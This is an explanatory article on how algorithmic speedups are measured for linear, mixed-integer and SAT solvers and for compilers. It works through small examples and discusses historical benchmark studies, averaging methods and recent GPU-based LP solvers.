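# Long-run speedups from algorithm research in solvers and compilers

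## Solvers, compilers and how an algorithmic speedup is measured

A solver is a program that takes a mathematical problem in a standard form and returns an answer together with a proof, or something close to one, that the answer is right. Airlines use solvers to assign crews to flights, and chip designers use them to check circuits. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. Researchers have been improving both kinds of program for decades, and many of the old versions still work, so anyone can measure the resulting speedup by timing an old version and a new one on the same computer.

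The record is relevant to two questions. Did the gains slow as more people and money went into the work? Do they resemble the gains in machine learning, where researchers have also kept reducing the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance?

### Four kinds of program

Suppose a workshop makes a profit of 5 on each table and 4 on each bench. A table takes 6 hours of labour and 1 sheet of wood, a bench takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. If it makes x tables and y benches, the task is to maximize 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. This is a linear program (LP), a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, for a profit of 21.

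If x and y must be whole numbers, because half a bench can't be sold, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program (MIP, or MILP in some papers), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The best plan is then 4 tables and no benches, which earns 20. Rounding the LP answer misses this plan. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 bench earns 19, and rounding up to 2 benches takes 26 hours of labour, which is more than is available. Most MIP solvers find the best plan by branch and bound. They split the problem into cases (at most one bench, or at least two), solve an LP for each, and drop any case that cannot beat the best whole-number plan so far. Here the case with two or more benches earns at most 18, so a solver that has already found the plan worth 20 can drop it. Every branch-and-bound MIP solver therefore contains an LP solver.

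A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. For example, the three clauses (a or b), (not a or b) and (not b or c) are all satisfied when b and c are true. If a fourth clause, (not b or not c), is added, no assignment works. A solver has to establish this without trying every assignment, since sixty variables already allow more than a billion billion of them. *ASlib* (2015), a library of data on solver performance, lists hardware and software verification, scheduling and planning among the uses of SAT solvers.

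The fourth kind, the optimizing compiler, translates source code into machine code and rewrites it to run faster without changing its results. For example, a loop that computes a[i] = b[i] × (x × y) for a thousand values of i performs 2,000 multiplications as written. If nothing in the loop changes x or y, the compiler can move the calculation of x × y ahead of the loop, so that it happens only once and 1,001 multiplications remain. To measure a compiler's progress, one times the program it produces, whereas with a solver one times the solver itself.

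### Running old code against new

These programs have to be compared by timing them, because theory is not much help in judging them. Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021) note in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* that worst-case analysis cannot distinguish one variant of branch and bound from another, because all of them have the same or similar worst cases as far as anyone knows.

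The fields kept their test problems. SAT solvers still read a file format from 1993, and the current series of annual competitions began in 2002. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) ran most of the competition winners, plus two important solvers from the 1990s, on the same hardware. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared commercial LP and MIP solvers from the start and end of that period in much the same way.

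Old solvers are hard to find and run. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) likened the search for twenty-year-old code to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of Siege, a strong solver from 2003, seems to be lost, and the surviving copy of its rival BerkMin would not run on a current Linux system. The historical record therefore consists of the solvers that somebody happened to keep, which tend to be the winners.

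The algorithmic speedup is how many times faster a newer program solves the same problems on the same hardware. The hardware speedup is how many times faster the same program runs on a newer machine. To estimate the hardware speedup, Koch and colleagues ran a solver from 2000 on 33 LPs, first on an 870 MHz Pentium III and then on a modern desktop processor. The newer machine was 21 times as fast on average, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. The two speedups multiply, so a program that is 9 times as fast, running on a machine that is 20 times as fast, solves the same problems 180 times as fast.

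Gains from algorithms can never be cleanly separated from gains from hardware, though. Fichte and colleagues counted how many of 200 SAT problems each solver finished within 900 seconds on a machine from 1999 and on one from 2019. On the 1999 machine, Grasp (1996) solved 73 and MapleSat19 (2019) solved 77, which looks like almost no progress in 23 years. On the 2019 machine, they solved 76 and 195. The researchers suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware. So even when both solvers run on the same machine, the measured progress depends on which machine is used. Most studies use the new one, which favours the new program.

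Compiler improvements can also affect the comparison. Biere and colleagues recompiled the old SAT solvers with a modern compiler, so both old and new solvers benefited from it. Koch and colleagues ran old programs as originally shipped, so better compilers could account for part of any speedup they measured. That part is probably small, because one routine that had apparently not changed in twenty years ran no faster in the new release than in the old one on the same machine.

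### Five problems and a dozen speedups

A single problem gives a single ratio. Trouble starts with the average. Here are invented running times for an old and a new program on one machine:

| Problem | Old program | New program | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 2 s | 1 |
| B | 10 s | 5 s | 2 |
| C | 80 s | 10 s | 8 |
| D | 1,600 s | 100 s | 16 |
| E | no answer before the time limit | 100 s | unknown |

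And here is the "average speedup", by method and by treatment of problem E:

| Treatment of E | Ratio of total times | Arithmetic mean of speedups | Geometric mean of speedups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 14.5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Limit of 1 hour, counted as 3,600 s | 24.4 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| Limit of 1 hour, counted double | 41.0 | 19.8 | 7.1 |
| Limit of 24 hours, counted as 86,400 s | 406 | 178 | 11.7 |

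The top row gives the ratio of total times, which equals the ratio of the arithmetic means of the times. It mostly reflects problem D, which accounts for 1,600 of the old program's 1,692 seconds. The arithmetic mean of the speedups has a worse defect, because it depends on which program is the baseline. Averaging the old-to-new ratios gives a speedup of 6.8, while averaging the new-to-old ratios and inverting the result gives 2.4. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for this reason. The geometric mean of n speedups is the nth root of their product. Here it is 4 whichever program is the baseline, and it also equals the ratio of the two programs' geometric mean times, 40 seconds and 10 seconds.

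Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, disagreed with the recommendation, arguing that time is the ultimate measure and that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". In one of Smith's examples, a computer takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 on another, while a second computer takes 10 and 100. The geometric mean rates them equal, although the first takes about nine times as long to run both programs. The objection is a good one if those two programs make up the actual workload. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, sensibly recommends the arithmetic mean of times where seconds saved matter, and the geometric mean where equal percentage gains count equally, as in a benchmark suite whose members have no natural weights. The geometric mean is therefore better suited to studying research progress, because a historical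 collection of test problems is nobody's actual workload.

The geometric mean, however, is overly sensitive to small changes in very short times. If the new program solved problem A in 0.02 seconds, it would save less than two seconds, but the geometric mean speedup over A to D would jump from 4 to 12.6. Solver researchers therefore use the shifted geometric mean. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) describes a version that adds a constant, typically 10 seconds, to every time, takes the geometric mean, and then subtracts the constant. With this shift, the speedup in the example rises only from 4.4 to 4.8.

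No choice of mean fixes problem E, because we know only that the old program needs more than the time limit. "At least 36 times" and "at least 864 times" are both true, and the larger figure comes only from setting a longer limit. If a timeout is counted as twice the limit, the result is no longer even a lower bound. The annual SAT Competition ranks solvers by this kind of penalized average, with a limit of 5,000 seconds in its 2025 rules. This is reasonable for a ranking, because it rewards solving more problems, but it is an arbitrary estimate of speed. Koch and colleagues could have obtained factors from 37 to 8,125 from their MIP runs, depending on the limit and penalty. They instead averaged only over problems that both generations solved and counted the rest separately. This underestimates the speedup, because the problems left out are those on which the new program gained most. SAT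 researchers mostly report the number of problems solved within a limit, which avoids the difficulty but gives no speedup, so SAT is hard to compare with the other fields.

### The virtual best solver

The measured speedup also depends on which old and new programs are compared. Koch and colleagues recall that around 2010 the three main commercial MIP solvers had about the same average time, but on individual problems the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. Someone with a hard problem would try all three, so Koch and colleagues compared virtual best solvers, which are imaginary solvers that use the fastest of a group of real solvers for each problem. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) points out that running the whole group in parallel is equivalent to using a virtual best solver.

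The choice of baseline changes what counts as progress. Suppose one old solver takes 10 and 1,000 seconds on two problems, and another takes 1,000 and 10. A new solver that takes 10 seconds on both is 10 times as fast as either old solver by the geometric mean, but no faster than their virtual best, which uses the faster old solver for each problem. Combining the old solvers' strengths is useful to users, but the field could already solve both problems in 10 seconds each.

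Real results shift in the same way. Fichte and colleagues also compared three new SAT solvers on the 1999 machine with three old ones on the 2019 machine. Individually, the new solvers solved 106, 98 and 77 problems and the old ones 93, 76 and 71, a modest advantage for algorithms over hardware. When each group was treated as a virtual best solver, both solved 124, because the old solvers had more varied strengths, which a comparison of only the best solver from each group would miss.

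### Which problems, and who has seen them

Test collections are biased in more than one direction. Koch and colleagues observe that a problem usually enters a collection because some solver struggled with it, which tilts the set toward hard cases. But people also avoid writing down models that no current solver can handle, so the set under-represents the problems that only later solvers will handle. Experimenters then drop the problems that are too easy, which raises the measured speedup, and a higher threshold raises it more. A panel at an October 2025 seminar added that many sets come from areas where existing tools already do well, and that a different mix of problems gives a different ranking (*Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, edited by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues).

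A public dispute in 2018 showed how much the choice of test problems can affect a solver comparison. Mittelmann, who has run independent solver benchmarks since the 1990s, recounts that the company Gurobi presented conference results on only 99 of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, the standard MIP collection. On those 99, its solver was 2.69 times as fast as IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as FICO's Xpress. Only the full set of 240 is a valid benchmark, and Gurobi apologized before the conference ended. IBM and FICO still demanded the removal of their results from the public tables. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, so the best-known independent comparison no longer covers the three solvers that had dominated it.

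Tuning to familiar problems is harder to spot than the choice of a convenient subset, and it nearly always makes the newer program look better than it is, because its developers had access to the old problems. The clearest case is an Intel compiler. SPEC (2023), which publishes the standard processor benchmarks, ruled that the compiler had used prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to apply a transformation of little use elsewhere. According to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, SPEC attached a warning about this to roughly 2,600 published results.

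Mittelmann checks whether solvers are tuned to his public test problems by keeping 16 of 65 LPs secret. Adding the secret problems to the 49 public ones raised the average time of one solver, XOPT, from 4.9 to 6.9 times that of the fastest, but barely changed the ratio for another, COPT. Tuning could explain XOPT's rise, but the 16 secret problems may simply have suited it badly. Every MIPLIB problem is public, so he shuffles the rows and columns, which leaves the problems mathematically unchanged.

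Each team in the SAT competition must now submit 20 new problems, and 184 of the 400 problems in the 2025 main track were new submissions. Biere and colleagues admit that developers train on past competitions and that they themselves have a stake in the contest. They ran their historical solvers on six problem sets from 2002 to 2022, and newer solvers did better on all six, including the 2002 set, which developers in 2022 had little reason to tune for. Tuning may therefore inflate the SAT gains, but it is unlikely to have produced them.

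### From a speedup to a doubling time

Studies cover different spans, so their speedups need a common unit. If speed grows at a steady rate and doubles every D years, then after T years it has grown by a factor S = 2^(T/D). Solving for D gives the doubling time:

D = T / log₂(S)

Koch and colleagues found an algorithmic speedup of about 50 for mixed-integer programming (MIP) over 20 years. That is 5.64 doublings, or one about every 3.5 years, which is equivalent to 22 percent a year. For compilers, Todd Proebsting proposed in 1998 a doubling time of 18 years, or about 4 percent a year. Scott (2001) set out to examine this rule in *On Proebsting's Law*.

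Taking the logarithm of S reduces the effect of errors in S. Had the MIP factor been 100 instead of 50, the doubling time would have been 3.0 years instead of 3.5. But a very loose measurement of S still leaves a wide range of possible doubling times. If twenty years separated the two programs in the invented example, the doubling time would be 10 years with a speedup of 4 and 2.3 years with a speedup of 406.

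A doubling time calculated from two endpoints also doesn't show how the rate of improvement varied between them. Biere and colleagues saw slow improvement in most years, with jumps every three to five years. Determining whether a field slowed down requires measurements at several dates, far enough apart that a single jump doesn't determine the result, and some measure of the research effort between them.

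## Linear programming from the simplex method to GPU solvers

Linear programming has the longest record of the four fields, with timings going back to hand calculation in 1947. Researchers have measured its algorithmic speedup over three periods since 1988. That speedup came from both better versions of old methods and new methods. Commercial solvers have long included the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods.

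### The simplex method and its dual

In the workshop example, a table earns 5 and a bench earns 4, and the plans that respect the limits on labour and wood fill a four-sided region. Its corners are no production at all, 4 tables, 3 benches, and the mix of 3 tables and 1.5 benches. At least one corner of such a region is a best plan, so the simplex method only moves from corner to corner:

1. Start at a corner, such as no production, with a profit of 0.
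2. Work out how fast the profit rises along each edge that leaves the corner. A table adds 5 and a bench adds 4, so the original version of the method chooses tables.
3. Follow that edge until a resource runs out. The labour is gone after 4 tables, at a profit of 20.
4. Repeat from the new corner. Each bench now takes 4 hours away from table-making, which costs two-thirds of a table, so it adds only 4 − 3.33 = 0.67. The wood runs out at 3 tables and 1.5 benches, at a profit of 21. Every edge from there lowers the profit, so the method stops.

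The last corner also gives a price for each resource, equal to the profit that one more unit would add. An hour of labour is worth 0.75 and a sheet of wood 0.50. At these prices, the labour and wood in a table cost 5 and those in a bench cost 4, which is what each earns. The whole stock of 24 hours and 6 sheets is worth 21, so no plan can earn more than 21. Finding the prices that give the lowest such bound is itself an LP, called the dual problem.

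The dual simplex method keeps prices that give a valid bound while the plan still breaks some limit, and each step repairs one violation. This suits branch and bound well, because branch and bound adds limits to an LP that the solver has just solved. Suppose the new limit is "at most one bench". The earlier plan, with 1.5 benches, breaks it, but the old prices are still valid, and a single step leads to 3.33 tables and 1 bench, at a profit of 20.67.

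### Barrier methods

A barrier method, also known as an interior-point method, approaches the best plan through the middle of the region. For the workshop it maximizes

5x + 4y + μ[ln x + ln y + ln(24 − 6x − 4y) + ln(6 − x − 2y)]

for smaller and smaller values of μ. The logarithms fall without limit as a product or an unused resource approaches zero, and this keeps the plan away from the edges. With μ = 1 the maximum is at about 3.10 tables and 0.99 benches, for a profit of 19.5. With μ = 0.1 it is at 3.06 tables and 1.38 benches, for a profit of 20.8. As μ shrinks toward zero, the plan approaches 3 tables and 1.5 benches.

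In practice, a solver takes a step toward the maximum, reduces μ and repeats. Barrier methods take few steps, but each is slow because it requires solving a large system of linear equations. They stop near a corner, or somewhere between corners if several plans tie for best. A procedure called crossover then moves the solution to an exact corner, which branch and bound needs so that the dual simplex method can restart from it.

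### From hand calculation to CPLEX

George Dantzig proposed the simplex method in 1947 while working for the US Air Force. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the method's first serious trial, a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days of hand calculation. In 1953 a punched-card machine solved a similar problem in about 8 hours. By the mid-1960s a mainframe code could handle about 1,000 constraints.

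In the mid-1980s most practitioners thought the simplex method was mature and only faster machines would bring further gains. Leonid Khachiyan had proved in 1979 that LPs can be solved in polynomial time (the worst-case number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but his method was too slow to use. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 paper gave a better bound and a method that worked in practice. AT&T's attempt to sell it failed, but other researchers noticed its connection with barrier methods from the 1960s and developed those methods into the codes that solvers still use. The competition also revived work on the simplex method, and two new solvers, CPLEX and IBM's OSL, soon dominated the market.

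Robert Bixby, who co-founded CPLEX in 1988 and later its rival Gurobi, found that from 1988 to 2004 the algorithms in CPLEX became about 3,300 times as fast and the machines about 1,600 times as fast, for a combined factor of 5.3 million. At those rates, algorithmic speed doubled every 1.4 years and hardware speed every 1.5 years. The algorithmic gain was even larger on one production-planning model with 1.6 million variables. Bixby (2017), in the talk *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, reports that solving it on a single 2 GHz machine took 29.8 days with the CPLEX of 1988, 1.5 hours with that of 1997 and 59.1 seconds with that of 2003. An earlier version of the talk, from 2015, names the algorithm as Dantzig's primal simplex. If all three runs used it, the entire 43,500-fold speedup came from better implementations of a method from 1947.

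### Where the speedup came from

An airline model known as LAU2 shows the effect of individual ideas. It has only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, yet in the late 1980s it had a reputation as unsolvable, and the first CPLEX made no headway on it in 7 hours on a Cray supercomputer. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, lists the times of a later version, CPLEX 3.0, on a workstation:

| Method | Time |
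|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 s |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's rule for choosing steps | 2,440 s |
| Barrier | 1,400 s |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge pricing | 273 s |

Switching from the primal to the dual simplex method gained a factor of 11, and a better rule for choosing steps, known as "pricing", gained another factor of 9. Dantzig's rule compares rates of improvement per unit, so its choice depends on the units. In the workshop example, it chooses tables over benches because their rates are 5 and 4, but counting benches in pairs raises their rate to 8, and the rule then chooses benches. Steepest-edge pricing divides each rate by the length of the step, which includes the changes in leftover labour and wood, and it chooses benches under both ways of counting. Before this work, solvers used the dual simplex method almost only inside branch and bound. Afterwards, it became the usual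 choice for solving LPs from scratch too.

Better sparse linear algebra also made LP solvers faster. Most entries in the matrix of a large LP are zero, since each constraint involves only a few variables, and better routines avoid storing and multiplying the zeros. The order in which a barrier method eliminates variables determines how many new nonzero entries appear. In the early 1990s CPLEX and the computer maker Silicon Graphics built a barrier solver about 40 times as fast as OSL. According to Bixby, better ordering contributed a factor of 3 to 4, a newer machine another 3 to 4, and eight processors 4 to 5. Much of the advantage therefore came from hardware, although the solver needed new code to use the eight processors.

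Presolve, which simplifies the problem before the main algorithm starts, made a smaller difference. If the workshop's LP also had the constraint "at most 5 tables", presolve would delete it, because there is only enough labour for 4. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, switched off the solvers' own presolve and supplied problems that an independent program had simplified. The simplification made Gurobi's dual simplex and barrier methods between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast on two sets of LPs, not counting the time it took. A solver's built-in presolve may give a larger speedup.

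### How good was the first CPLEX?

The 3,300-fold figure compares the best of three algorithms in 2004 with the primal simplex method in an early version of CPLEX. CPLEX started in 1983 as code for Bixby's classroom and was first sold in 1987. If better LP codes already existed elsewhere, part of the speedup was CPLEX catching up with them.

Better codes existed for mainframes. Bixby recounts a 1986 comparison in which LINDO, the most successful of the personal-computer codes tested, took about 166 times as long as IBM's mainframe code MPSX/370. The mainframe was roughly 15 times as fast, which leaves a factor of 11 for the software. If the first CPLEX also took 11 times as long as the best code of 1988, the field's speedup from 1988 to 2004 would be about 300 instead of 3,300, and the doubling time would be 1.9 years instead of 1.4.

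That correction may be too large, because CPLEX was not LINDO and the test problems were small. The mainframe codes also had serious weaknesses. Around 1990, MPSX took almost three hours to solve some LPs with about 1,500 constraints, if it solved them at all. But the barrier code OB1 solved LAU2 in 1,200 seconds when CPLEX still had difficulty with it, so a virtual best solver from around 1990 would have been much faster than CPLEX alone on some problems. The broad result still holds, because even a tenfold error in the baseline leaves a doubling time of about two years, much shorter than in the periods that followed.

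### Slower gains after 1997

There are two later measurements. A CPLEX study that Koch and colleagues summarize covers 1997 to 2001, and their own study compares solvers from around 2001 and 2020.

| Period | What the study compared | Algorithmic speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | Primal simplex in the first CPLEX with the fastest of three methods in a later one | 3,300 | 1.4 years |
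| 1997–2001 | CPLEX versions on 677 LPs | 2.3 | 3.3 years |
| 2001–2020 | Virtual best of three solvers with virtual best of five, on 56 LPs | 9 | 6.3 years |

The table shows a steady slowdown, but much of the difference between the first two periods, which overlap, comes from the size of the problems. On models with more than 500,000 constraints, the speedup from 1997 to 2001 was over 20 rather than 2.3, a doubling time of less than a year. The production-planning model, with 400,000 constraints, shows no slowdown. Its solution time halved about once a year from 1988 to 1997 and slightly faster from 1997 to 2003. A small LP that already takes only a second has little left to gain, so a collection with many such problems will show slow progress however much the large ones speed up.

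The baseline for the period after 2001 was stronger than for the first period. Koch and colleagues started from the best of three mature solvers, which already had the improvements of the 1990s, so nobody could gain a factor of ten by catching up. Other choices favoured the new solvers. The researchers took most of the problems from benchmarks that are hard for current solvers and dropped those that the old solvers finished in under 10 seconds. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores, whereas the old ones mostly used one, so some of the factor of 9 comes from code that exploits newer hardware. Both generations solved 56 of the 60 LPs within a day, so the average leaves out few problems, unlike in mixed-integer programming. Koch and colleagues found that the old solvers could finish every LP in the set with enough time and memory.

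A slowdown after about 2004 is therefore real, even if it was less smooth than it appears in the table. In 2017 Bixby still wrote that "there has been little progress since 2004", although he had a commercial reason to say the opposite. By 2022 he dated the pause from 2004 to about 2015 and said the simplex method had become another three times faster on large models in the seven years since, a doubling time of 4.4 years. A ninefold gain over two decades is compatible with this if the solvers improved quickly at the start and end of the period and hardly at all in between. Koch and colleagues add that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster. The speedup came from having more algorithms to choose from, the fastest of which was faster than the best one before.

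Solvers made more progress in the size of LP they could handle. The LP zib03, made public in January 2008, has 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, and no code could solve it at the time. In April 2009 Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX in 139 days. The barrier method needed about 256 GB of memory, more than was easily available, so the program kept its data on disk and each step took 56 hours. About a decade later a modern solver took 16.5 hours, which is 200 times as fast, but its machine had 88 cores and 2 TB of memory, compared with eight threads on the earlier one. Most of this gain is probably due to hardware, since keeping the data in memory removes the main bottleneck of the 2009 run.

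### First-order methods and GPUs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of simple cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. According to Koch and colleagues, no leading LP or MIP solver used one as late as 2020. Simplex steps must run in sequence, and the equations in a barrier method are hard to divide among thousands of cores and take up a lot of memory. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, tested 383 LPs averaging 5 MB. Factorizing the barrier method's matrix took another 481 MB on average, while multiplying the LP's own matrix by a vector took 1 MB.

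First-order methods need only such multiplications. The one behind the current solvers is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which adjusts the plan and the prices in turn:

new plan = old plan + η(c − Aᵀ · prices)

new prices = old prices + σ(A · (2 · new plan − old plan) − b)

Here c holds the profit on each product, A the resources each product needs, and b the stock of each resource, while η and σ are step sizes. Any negative result becomes zero. The first line raises output of a product when its profit exceeds the cost of its resources, and the second raises the price of a resource when the plan needs more than the stock. In the workshop, with step sizes of 0.1 and everything starting at zero, output grows by 0.5 tables and 0.4 benches a step. On the fourth step, the plan given by "2 · new plan − old plan" in the second line would need 6.5 sheets of wood, more than the 6 available.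 Wood gets a positive price, and output grows more slowly from then on. The term "2 · new plan − old plan" extrapolates the plan one step ahead. Without it, the plan and the prices can spiral away from the solution, as Lu and Yang show on a small example.

Plain PDHG converges too slowly for general use. In 2021, a team at Google published PDLP, which adds presolve, problem rescaling, adaptive step sizes and periodic restarts. It ran on CPUs. The first GPU version, *cuPDLP.jl* (2023), was more than 100 times as fast as Gurobi's methods on quite a few problems, and its advantage over the CPU version grew with problem size.

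Within six months, the method was in the commercial solvers COPT and Xpress, the open-source solver HiGHS, and cuOpt, a package from the GPU maker NVIDIA. Gurobi said in 2023 that all the evidence showed GPUs to be poorly suited to its needs, but it released a GPU version for public testing in September 2025.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Published speedups vary widely. NVIDIA advertises cuOpt as over 5,000 times faster than CPU-based solvers. *Using GPUs to Solve LPs*, by Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez, reports that Gurobi's developers found PDHG better than their default method on only 72 of 2,633 models, and more than twice as fast on 17. Both companies have a commercial interest in these comparisons. The choice of problems explains part of the gap, and the required accuracy explains much of the rest.

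In GPU tests, PDHG commonly stops at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so the total constraint violation is at most about one ten-thousandth of the size of the numbers on the constraints' right-hand sides. The simplex method traditionally allows each constraint an absolute error of 10⁻⁶. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (Rothberg, 2025) reports that on pilot87, an old test problem, PDHG left a constraint violated by 0.004 even at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, whereas the largest violation in the dual simplex solution was 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Many users will not notice an error of 0.004, but those who want an exact corner need crossover to remove it.

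Three sets of benchmarks compare CPU and GPU solvers on known hardware. Mittelmann (2025), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, ran COPT on a desktop Intel processor and on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, without crossover. Lu and Tang compared solvers on an H100 with solvers on 16 AMD server cores, also without crossover. Rothberg, a co-founder of Gurobi, used a machine that combines a 72-core CPU with an H100, and required both the CPU and GPU solvers to return an exact corner solution. Gurobi's default in that test runs the simplex and barrier methods at the same time on the CPU.

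| Problems | Accuracy of the GPU method | Fastest CPU method | Speed of GPU relative to CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelmann's 65 LPs | Not stated | COPT | 1.2 |
| 49 of the same LPs | 10⁻⁴ | Gurobi barrier | 7.5 |
| 49 of the same LPs | 10⁻⁸ | Gurobi barrier | 2.6 |
| 383 LPs derived from MIPLIB | 10⁻⁴ | MOSEK | 7.4 |
| 383 LPs derived from MIPLIB | 10⁻⁸ | MOSEK | 2.2 |
| 43 of Mittelmann's LPs | Exact corner | Gurobi default | 0.36 |
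| 90 LPs chosen to suit PDHG | Exact corner | Gurobi default | 3.0 |

The middle rows come from Lu and Tang, whose CPU solvers worked to a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁸ throughout. Only the rows at 10⁻⁸ therefore compare GPU and CPU solvers at the same tolerance, and there the GPU's advantage falls from a factor of about 7 to between 2 and 3. Part of the advantage on the 49 LPs arises because Gurobi's barrier method failed on four of them, and each failure counts as 15,000 seconds. Its average over the 45 LPs it solved works out at 27 seconds, and the fastest GPU solver's average over the 48 it solved works out at 16. The two sets of problems differ slightly, but the ratio is below 2. Mittelmann's time limits also favor the GPU. CPU solvers have 15,000 seconds and GPU solvers only 1,000, so an unsolved problem adds less to a GPU solver's average.

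Requiring an exact corner solution removes PDHG's speed advantage on typical problems. Rothberg's default CPU method was 2.75 times as fast as PDHG with crossover on Mittelmann's set, and PDHG was faster only on the 90 problems he had picked because it did well on them. He partly remedied this by starting several crossovers from intermediate PDHG solutions and keeping the first to finish, which made PDHG with crossover 1.5 times as fast on Mittelmann's set and 1.24 times as fast on the 90 problems.

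The methods complement each other. In January 2026 the site *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* calculated a virtual best solver, which uses the fastest solver's time on each problem, from the results for the 65 LPs. It took 0.31 times as long as cuOpt, the fastest individual solver. Running both kinds of method at once therefore saves far more time than the comparison of averages suggests.

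### A new algorithm that needs new hardware

GPUs have ended the slow period for very large LPs, but not clearly for LPs of ordinary size solved to full accuracy. In both cases, experiments that changed only the algorithm or only the hardware show that the gain doesn't divide neatly into an algorithmic speedup and a hardware speedup.

The threefold advantage required both PDHG and a GPU. The older barrier method gained little from a GPU when Touretzky and colleagues ran Gurobi's version on two large models. It improved on 64 cores of a recent AMD processor by only 7 percent for a timetabling model and was about equal for a mining model. On a 16-core AMD machine without a GPU, Rothberg found the default method 5.1 times as fast as PDHG on Mittelmann's problems and 1.3 times as fast even on the 90 chosen to suit PDHG. A GPU runs PDHG's steps about 25 times as fast as that machine on large models.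 Fichte and colleagues likewise found the newer SAT solver far ahead on the new machine but barely ahead on the old one.

Algorithmic speedup is measured with the hardware held fixed, so PDHG counts as almost no progress on a CPU and as substantial progress on an H100. The H100 result seems more useful for judging research, because GPUs had been widely available for a decade before anyone found an LP method that used them well. But the size of the gain depends on investment in chips by people outside LP research.

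Algorithms in the new family of methods are improving on fixed hardware. In Mittelmann's tests of October 2025, COPT's GPU solver was 2.2 times as fast as cuPDLP-C, an open-source GPU solver from December 2023, on the same H100. On the public problems alone the factor was 4.1, so some of the apparent gain may come from tuning to those problems. A doubling in under two years would match the pace of the 1990s, but a first version is easy to beat, as the first CPLEX was. Newer hardware also helps. When Mittelmann moved from the H100 to the newer B200 in early 2026, the average times of four solvers fell by factors of 1.2 to 1.6, though software updates contributed and three of the four solved slightly fewer problems.

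Older methods fail on the largest LPs because factorization runs out of memory. In Mittelmann's additional tests on the B200, three of the four GPU solvers took under ten minutes to solve a problem with 61 million variables and 476 million nonzero entries. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) describes a solver that used eight GPUs to solve a problem with 1.185 billion variables. That solver succeeded on nine of the eleven very large problems in Google's collection, but the CPU version of PDLP had already solved eight. At this scale, the change of algorithm accounts for most of what became solvable, and GPUs mainly reduce solution time.

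Few existing test sets contain such problems. Touretzky and colleagues concede that their 2,633 models are heavily biased toward LPs that the simplex and barrier methods can already solve.

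## Mixed-integer programming solvers since the 1990s

A MIP solver solves a linear program (LP) for each case it examines, so every improvement in LP algorithms also speeds up MIP. Most MIP research since the 1990s has aimed at a further speedup by reducing the number of cases examined. The measured algorithmic speedups for MIP are larger than those for LP over the same years, and they vary much more from problem to problem.

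### Branch and cut on a small problem

Suppose the workshop needs a saw to make tables and can hire one for 3. Let z be 1 if it hires the saw and 0 if it does not. The task is now to maximize 5x + 4y − 3z under the same limits on labour and wood, with x, y and z whole numbers. Another constraint must stop the workshop from making tables without the saw, and a modeller in a hurry might write it as x ≤ 100z.

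The solver starts with the LP relaxation, which is the LP that remains when it ignores the whole-number requirement. The best LP plan has 3 tables, 1.5 benches and 0.03 of a saw. Its profit of 20.91 is an upper bound on what any real plan can earn. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases:

| Case | Best LP plan | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 3 tables, 1.5 benches, 0.03 saws | 20.91 |
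| No saw | 3 benches | 12 |
| Saw | 3 tables, 1.5 benches | 18 |
| Saw, at least 2 benches | 2 tables, 2 benches | 15 |
| Saw, at most 1 bench | 3.33 tables, 1 bench | 17.67 |
| Saw, at most 1 bench, at most 3 tables | 3 tables, 1 bench | 16 |
| Saw, at most 1 bench, at least 4 tables | 4 tables | 17 |

Each row is a node of the search tree, and the first is the root. After seven LPs, the solver has proved that the best solution has 4 tables and a profit of 17.

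Presolve rewrites the problem before the solver runs the first LP. There is only enough labour for 4 tables, so presolve can replace x ≤ 100z with x ≤ 4z and still allow the same whole-number plans. In the LP, however, making 3 tables now requires paying for 0.75 of a saw, which lowers the bound from 20.91 to 18.75.

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the current LP plan breaks. Halving the labour constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12. Adding the wood constraint, x + 2y ≤ 6, gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, so the workshop can make at most 4.5 items. The number of items must be whole, so x + y ≤ 4. The LP plan, with 4.5 items, breaks this constraint. According to the lecture slides *Presolve and Cutting Planes* (2009), presolve turns the original model into a new one, while the solver adds cuts to an existing model to exclude a particular LP solution.

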